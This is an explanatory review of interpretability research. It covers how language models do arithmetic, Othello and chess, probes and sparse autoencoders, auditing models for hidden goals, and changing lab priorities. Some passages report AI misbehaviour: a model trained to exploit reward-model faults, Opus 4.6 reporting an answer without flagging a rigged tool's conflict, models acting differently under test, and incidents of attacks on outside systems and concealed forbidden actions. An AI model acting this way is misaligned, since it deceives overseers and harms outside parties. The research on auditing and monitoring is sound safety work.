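Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about activations, have an additional weakness because the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. When one oracle was asked about a model's response to a request about electronic locks, it made up an explanation involving memorable brand names. Oracles are more convenient when a researcher already knows what to ask, but an unprompted description can reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

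| Method | What a person reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Labelled features and their effects on one another | Missing features and unexplained attention |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Missing information that has no suitable word |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | An answer guessed from the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few paragraphs | Invented details |

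Descriptions in words are most useful when researchers can check them in another way. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the message had been translated into English but the answer had not.

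In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph showed that its final answer depended more on that earlier result than on the tool's. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy but had probably not planned to deceive.

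## Algorithms or collections of rules of thumb

Opus 4.6 had apparently computed 491 before it used the calculator, but this does not show how. It may have followed a general method for arithmetic, or it may have combined many narrow rules that together usually give the right number. Reverse engineers could write down a general method in a few lines, but a collection of rules would take far longer to describe, and no shorter description might exist.

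If any step-by-step procedure counts as an algorithm, so does a long list of rules, and the difference is one of degree. Researchers can look for it in three places:

| | Compact algorithm | Collection of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Stays about the same as the task grows | Grows with the task |
| Reuse | The same parts work on nearly every input | Each part works on some inputs |
| Outside the training range | Keeps working | Fails where no rule applies |

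The addition method that children learn needs 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A table of answers needs 10,000 entries for numbers up to 99 and a million for numbers up to 999. Rules of thumb lie in between. For example, the rule that two even numbers have an even sum covers many cases but never determines the answer by itself.

The same network can learn different kinds of solution. Whittington and Dorrell describe a version of "exclusive or" with a third input that also reveals the right answer. A small network learns to read the third input with two neurons if that input differs a lot between the two answers, but if the difference is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each combination of the other two inputs. Researchers therefore have to examine each task separately. In language models, they have examined addition most closely.

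### Three accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 - 68 =". By copying activations between prompts, they found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where later feedforward layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough for any one operation.

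Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

Several imprecise rules can single out one number. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 155 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all three. Each rule in the model adds to the scores of many numbers, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

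Nikankin and colleagues tested this by deleting all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule should cover, and generally by less on other prompts. Deleting neurons for several rules that applied to the same prompt did much more damage than deleting as many neurons for rules that didn't apply. When the model made mistakes, enough rules applied, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than when it answered correctly.

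In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually during training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small networks that learned modular addition first memorised answers and then switched to computing them with waves.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They started with how the models represent numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities describe the representation well:

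```
a,  cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)      for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

The number itself gives a position along a line, and each value of T gives a position on a circle. Moving along a line while going around a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, a model could add their positions on the line and their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | What follows about the answer |
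|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |
| T = 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |

As in clock addition, the circles with shorter periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the T = 100 circle but 36 degrees apart on the T = 10 circle.

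To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the nine-quantity description of the right number. This changed the right answer's score 86% as much as using the right number's real activations did. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent more about numbers than these nine quantities.

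In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the end of the prompt. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later feedforward layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the new helix with the trigonometric identities behind clock addition, but they could not isolate that step. They acknowledge that the model may also use other methods.

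The third account comes from Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes:

```
rough size:   near 36 + near 60         →  near 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9     →  ends in 5
together:                                  95
```

The rough route can be wrong by a few units without changing the answer, because the nearest other numbers that end in 5 are 85 and 105. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph shows.

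Haiku also uses the "6 + 9" feature outside arithmetic problems, for example when it has to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Journals typically publish one volume a year, so the year is the volume number plus a fixed starting year, here 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

### Whether the accounts conflict

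| Account | Models | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Delete the neurons for rules that apply to a prompt |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Replace activations with a fitted helix |
| Two routes | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trace a sum and swap features |

The first two accounts cover two of the same models, so differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 follows a rule, but it could compute that rule from the circle for T = 10. Similarly, a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 could use the line. The helix would then be the data structure, and the rules would be operations on it. Haiku's two routes would also be consistent with this, since one needs only approximate size and the other needs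 only the position on the circle for T = 10.

Researchers still disagree about whether these operations add up to a single rotation. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with a line and waves. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

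The number of neurons involved favours rules of thumb, since a rotation needs far fewer than several thousand. The evidence on reuse is mixed. Haiku's "6 + 9" feature works in very different texts, but in Llama3-8B roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. Neither study of open models tested much longer numbers, because both used only numbers that fit in a single token. GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums right even within the range from 0 to 99. An exact algorithm would get them all right, but a rotation carried out imprecisely could also produce this many errors.

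In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

### A board and a thousand patterns

Games are easier to study because researchers know the rules. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of random games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but over 99% of its predictions are legal.

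Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount how researchers found the board in the network's activations. In 2023, Li and colleagues used probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and others then used linear probes to read off whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were more than 99% accurate. The network had stored the board in a simple form, but with different variables from the ones researchers first looked for.

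Editing this internal board changes the predicted moves, so the network uses it. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer version encodes the board, while only deeper versions use it to make predictions.

The board is a clear example of a data structure, but the way the network fills it in and reads it looks less tidy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes a rule by which the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 with B4 and C4 occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct its errors.

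The post also found that individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. All 1,036 are instances of a single rule. A move to an empty square is legal if a line from that square, in any of eight directions, passes over one or more of the opponent's pieces and then reaches one of the player's own. A short program could generate the whole list by applying this rule to every square, direction and distance.

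Commenters on the post made a related objection. An ordinary program for checking moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if a machine ran them all at once, they would look like unrelated rules. Working out the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Researchers therefore need to check whether a short description generates the rules, not just count them. A short description does generate the legal-move patterns, but the unreliable rule about A4 looks more like a real rule of thumb.

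Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network such rules can explain. They trained decision trees, which apply a short series of yes-or-no tests to the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In layer 5, trees at most four tests deep explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the best-predicted neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves well, but it did much worse when they deleted those neurons.

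For squares outside the middle of the board, deleting the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal reduced that square's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same square legal, the same drop occurred in only 0.76% of cases. The rules matter, but the network usually had another way to find the move. More than half the neurons in layer 5 also lack a short rule of this kind.

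### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player can choose a move by recognising a familiar pattern or by working out what will happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether a network looks ahead in this second way. They studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the search program that normally works with it. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

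In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing those for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Measured in log-odds, as in the study, the most influential of the other 61 squares they compared had less than a third of that effect.

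They also found an attention head that carries information from this later square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting that connection to zero had a greater effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict the player's following move with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence of a look-ahead mechanism, though only in puzzles chosen because they seemed to require one.

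Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the look-ahead mechanism does not always decide the network's move. They read off the move the network would choose after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles that it solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. In 87% of them, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

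Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. When they pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. Someone who had found only the look-ahead algorithm would predict the wrong move in such puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues that found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to marked squares.

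### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a compact law in a different way. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance:

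```
F ∝ m1 × m2 / r²
```

To find out whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces. They then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas it found were nonsense and differed between five sets of solar systems. For one set, the formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which does not include the distance. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

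The researchers see the network as a collection of rules that work for particular tasks. They got a similar result for Othello. When they trained a network further to output the board, the board it produced was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

One objection is that the test measures how a network adapts to a new task, not how it performed the old one. Another is that the network could have predicted orbits correctly without representing a planet's mass, because that mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration. A heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same orbit while subject to very different forces. The second objection might explain errors about mass, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance.

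Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified a problem with the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore gravity, hard to calculate.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary coordinates and adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use:

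| Past positions available | How well probes recover the shape of the ellipse (R²) | How well probes recover the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network that predicted orbits from a long history of positions apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. When the network was given only two positions, it represented the force, as Newton's method requires. It predicted orbits better with the long history, so in that case training did not favor learning about forces.

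This weakens the conclusion that a network that predicts accurately without Newton's law must use a patchwork of rules. Fitting an ellipse is also a compact method, and a test for Newton's law would miss it. But Liu and colleagues did not show that the original network fitted ellipses, and they used probes but did not intervene on the activations. Researchers who test a language model for one algorithm and don't find it may likewise have missed a different one.

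### A program or an annotated database

If a network relies on a compact algorithm, a correct description lets people predict what it will do with untested inputs. If it relies mostly on rules and facts, the result of reverse-engineering would look more like an annotated database, with each entry recording when a rule applies and what it contributes to the output. For a large language model, the memorised facts alone could fill thousands of books.

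Such a database would still be useful. People could search it for the rules behind a particular mistake, delete an entry and check whether the mistake disappears. A computer could add up the contributions of all the rules that apply to an input. But it would be much harder to show that the model never does something, because any entry might make it do so, and several individually harmless entries might have a harmful effect together.

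In Othello-GPT, one rule generates 1,036 patterns, which suggests that some databases can be compressed. The chess network shows that a compact algorithm may need a list of exceptions. A large language model probably contains both kinds of content, and the proportions may vary by task. Finding out how far the model can be reduced to a program would require knowing how many of its rules follow from a few shorter ones and how often the remaining rules override those.

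## Whether understanding the mechanism beats simpler methods in practice

Reverse-engineering a model takes a lot of work. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests, or find out whether a model has a hidden goal, can also try simpler methods. Since 2025, several groups have compared the two approaches on such tasks.

### Dictionary features as detectors of harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect users who ask a model for something harmful. The usual method is a linear probe, which gives every activation h a learned weight and adds up the results. They compared it with sparse probes, which use only k features f from an autoencoder's dictionary:

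```
linear probe:  score = w1 h1 + w2 h2 + ... + wn hn + b
sparse probe:  score = v1 f1 + ... + vk fk + b
```

Training a linear probe amounts to finding one direction in the activations. It takes labelled examples but no knowledge of how the model works.

The researchers expected sparse probes to work better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that happens to separate harmful from harmless examples, including punctuation. A probe built on a few readable features for danger or violence should be less likely to rely on such coincidences.

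They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to count the request's words. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters.

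| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One dictionary feature | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 dictionary features | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse than the linear probe |

The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The dictionary also lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

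Smith and colleagues are not sure why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, or it may, but the dictionary lacks the right features. They also came to doubt that even a perfect dictionary should outperform the linear probe, since it would also include features for misleading patterns. Because the probe was almost perfect, no other method could have beaten it by much on this test.

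The dictionary did help reveal a flaw in the prompts. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two sets. The researchers removed this difference and others like it before comparing the probes. If they hadn't, the linear probe would probably have learned to rely on question marks, so the comparison understates what the dictionary contributed.

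Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on a wide range of datasets, including difficult cases with very few examples or many wrong labels. Dictionaries sometimes beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve the results. Simple methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest, could also find faults in the data. Bricken and colleagues, however, found dictionaries slightly better at detecting biological misuse. Smith and colleagues concluded that dictionaries are still useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but that the field had probably invested too much in them.

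### The search for a hidden goal

A probe needs examples of what it should detect, but people who audit a model often don't know what is wrong with it. Marks and colleagues recreated this situation at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a language model on documents about faults in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those faults. Its hidden goal was to do whatever it believed these graders would reward. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing about the goal or the training.

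Three teams found the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal.

The trial shows that auditors benefit from more access, but not how much of the benefit came from the model's internals, because the three teams with access to the internals also had the training data. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison. The teams that used dictionary features needed them mainly as clues about where to look, and nobody had to work out how the model computed its answers.

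*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools later took on the same challenge and uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it.

Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, to find out which tools help an auditing agent most. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that had other language models write varied prompts. Behaviours were also easier to find when the model had learned them from invented documents rather than from demonstrations.

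By May 2026, tools that read activations had improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into paragraphs. Agents with these autoencoders did better on an automated auditing benchmark than agents without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data. But the autoencoders don't explain how a model computes anything. Behaviour that researchers implant may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

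### Which results needed a mechanism

Results from these trials and from earlier case studies differ in how much the researchers had to understand:

| Result | What it took |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests to Gemma | A direction in the activations |
| Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise tests | A direction |
| Stopping a model from refusing requests | A direction |
| Finding a hidden goal | Clues from features, descriptions, data or behaviour |
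| Tracing Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian to faulty data | Descriptions of activations, then a search of the data |
| Disrupting Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks with "@@" | The heads that count characters |
| Predicting when a sparse model closes too few brackets | The way it averages open brackets |
| Calculating the error rate of a 10-parameter network | Nearly the whole algorithm |

A direction is enough when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change. For Sonnet 4.5, the best direction came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, and dictionary features did no better. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, similarly argues that dictionaries help suggest explanations nobody expected but do worse than simpler methods once researchers know what they are looking for.

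In the last three results, researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to predict which inputs would cause mistakes, or how often mistakes would happen, without first collecting examples of those mistakes. A probe cannot do this because it needs training examples. So far, though, these predictions concern line breaks, brackets and a tiny network, not dangerous behaviour.

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

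The strongest call for investment is Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants something like a medical scan for AI that would probably find most kinds of problem in a model, including a tendency to deceive. Outputs are poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would try to produce reassuring ones. A good enough view of the internals might also let developers block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. The law also requires an explanation for some uses, such as mortgage decisions.

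Amodei expected such a scan within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged companies and academics to work on interpretability, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also supported export controls on chips, partly to give researchers more time. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was arguing for pacing the development of the most advanced models, although he still considered the 2023 calls for a pause premature.

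Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in their May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that complex systems do not reduce to simple mechanisms. Weather forecasters, for example, predict storms from pressure and temperature without following individual molecules, and a list of every molecule's movements would not help them. On this view, researchers should look for patterns at a higher level than individual neurons and connections. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Reverse engineering*, lists the essay among the main critiques.

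*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, takes the opposite view. It points out that biologists have learned much about complex systems despite imperfect measurements, while researchers can record everything in a neural network and repeat any experiment. It also estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full-time, so slow progress might partly reflect a lack of effort.

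Perfect access to a model's internals helps researchers, but it doesn't shorten the explanation. Turner and colleagues could measure every connection in a model with 2.9 million parameters, and millions of those connections still mattered. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger against the hope for one short account of a whole model than against explanations of particular behaviours. Researchers have explained one such behaviour, how the model Haiku breaks lines, in some detail.

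In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress had been disappointing. Dictionaries still left large errors, and models' backup routes made experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly worked over many steps with tools, so there was more to explain. Partial knowledge had already proved useful. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, preferably sooner because very capable AI might arrive within two to five.

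The team now starts with a goal, such as making models behave the same whether or not they are being tested. It picks a measurable task on a current model that should track progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they aim to check whether they can confirm their findings on such a task. The team regrets not doing this earlier. It spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of dictionaries without knowing how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful.

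Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim. One argument for it is that an account of how each model chooses its answers might distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only when it expects scrutiny, which test scores may not do. Such an account might also help with later models, whereas a direction found for one model may have to be found again for the next.

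Critics also argue that the pragmatic approach selects against understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and interpretability researchers have to compete on the same scores as people who skip it. The projects that continue are the ones that raise a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. A steering vector can raise a score without explaining how the model works, while a discovery about how a model represents numbers may not raise one, even if it later turns out to be important.

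Nanda's team replies that a task can measure understanding directly. The task might be to predict what an intervention will do, or to find a small change to a prompt that should stop a bad behaviour. For example, if a single direction controls refusals, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. This answers part of the criticism, but such a task is a good test only if passing it requires understanding. The agent in AuditBench did best at finding hidden goals by writing good prompts, although the task was supposed to require understanding the model.

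The team calls ambitious research one bet among several and does not say it should stop, but thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more with the pragmatic approach. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to divide a small number of researchers between the two approaches. The team also wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, which puts research at a disadvantage if its benefits would come only after researchers understood most of a model.

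### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

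Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning reveals less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know how the model represented its situation and which details led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The answers may also affect what developers do next, because a model that attacks a real company's network while representing it as a simulation needs a different fix from one that represents it as real and attacks anyway.

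Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for this translation. Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are most useful as an extra check that may catch something the model's written reasoning leaves out. This falls well short of the reliable detection that Anthropic had hoped to achieve by 2027.

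The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but it now studies larger patterns, such as the global workspace, as well as individual components. Lindsey's reasons for the shift are mainly urgency and practicality. They show that one of the groups with the most experience of reverse-engineering models now expects other work to be more useful in the near term, but they do not show that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

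### What automation could change

Complete descriptions might become practical if AI agents did most of the work. By late 2026, agents had experimented on a language model's neurons and described them, as Tigges and colleagues reported. Agents had also found hidden goals by then. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, reports that Anthropic's research agents had made initial progress in locating parts of models connected with alignment problems. Cammarata hopes that researchers will test explanations of circuits "at agentic scale". Nobody has yet used agents to produce a full account of a large language model.

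Automation makes it affordable to list a model's parts sooner than to explain how they work together. If each description costs 10 cents, agents could describe a million neurons for $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. But a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and describing every pair would cost $50 billion. Agents could skip most pairs because they hardly matter. Even so, describing the roughly 8 million connections that carry most of the benefit in Turner and colleagues' tiny model would cost $800,000.

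People cannot read millions of descriptions, so researchers usually have to check them with another model that predicts activity from each one. Smith and colleagues scored descriptions by how well these predictions correlated with the real activity.

An average of such scores can be very misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 9,000 rare features that score 0.9 and 1,000 common ones that score 0.1:

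| | Rare features | Common features |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of tokens on which each is active | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number active per token | 0.09 | 100 |

The unweighted average is 0.82, although nearly every feature active at a typical token is unreadable. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives an average of 0.10. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting this weighted average as well.

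A model that checks another model's descriptions may also make the same mistakes, such as the familiar class names that Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly gave to Ahmed's reordered outputs. Interventions and predictions about new inputs are better checks because their results don't depend on how convincing a description sounds. Implanted behaviours help in the same way because the researchers know the right answer.

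People can check a random sample themselves, but many errors could remain. If they check 300 descriptions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. In a collection of 8 million, that could still mean nearly 80,000 wrong descriptions, and one of them might be the description of a dangerous mechanism.

Even a completely accurate description of this size would be too large for anyone to hold in mind, but that alone would not prevent understanding. No engineer remembers every line of an operating system, but engineers can look up any part, follow it and see how it fits into the whole. An automated account of a language model could work the same way if its summaries were accurate and people could trace each one to the underlying details. It would then meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation help a person follow the behaviour it accounts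 for.

An account of an AI model that only a computer can follow could be very valuable even if it gave no one an understanding of the model. It might allow a computer to calculate how often the model will fail, which is what ARC is working towards. Similarly, in 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The proof showed that the theorem is true, but many mathematicians complained that it did not explain why.

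If people could not read the account, they would also have to decide in advance which questions they wanted it to answer. Many useful findings so far have been things nobody was looking for, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data or the fact that Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line. People would depend on AI agents to notice such things and report them honestly.
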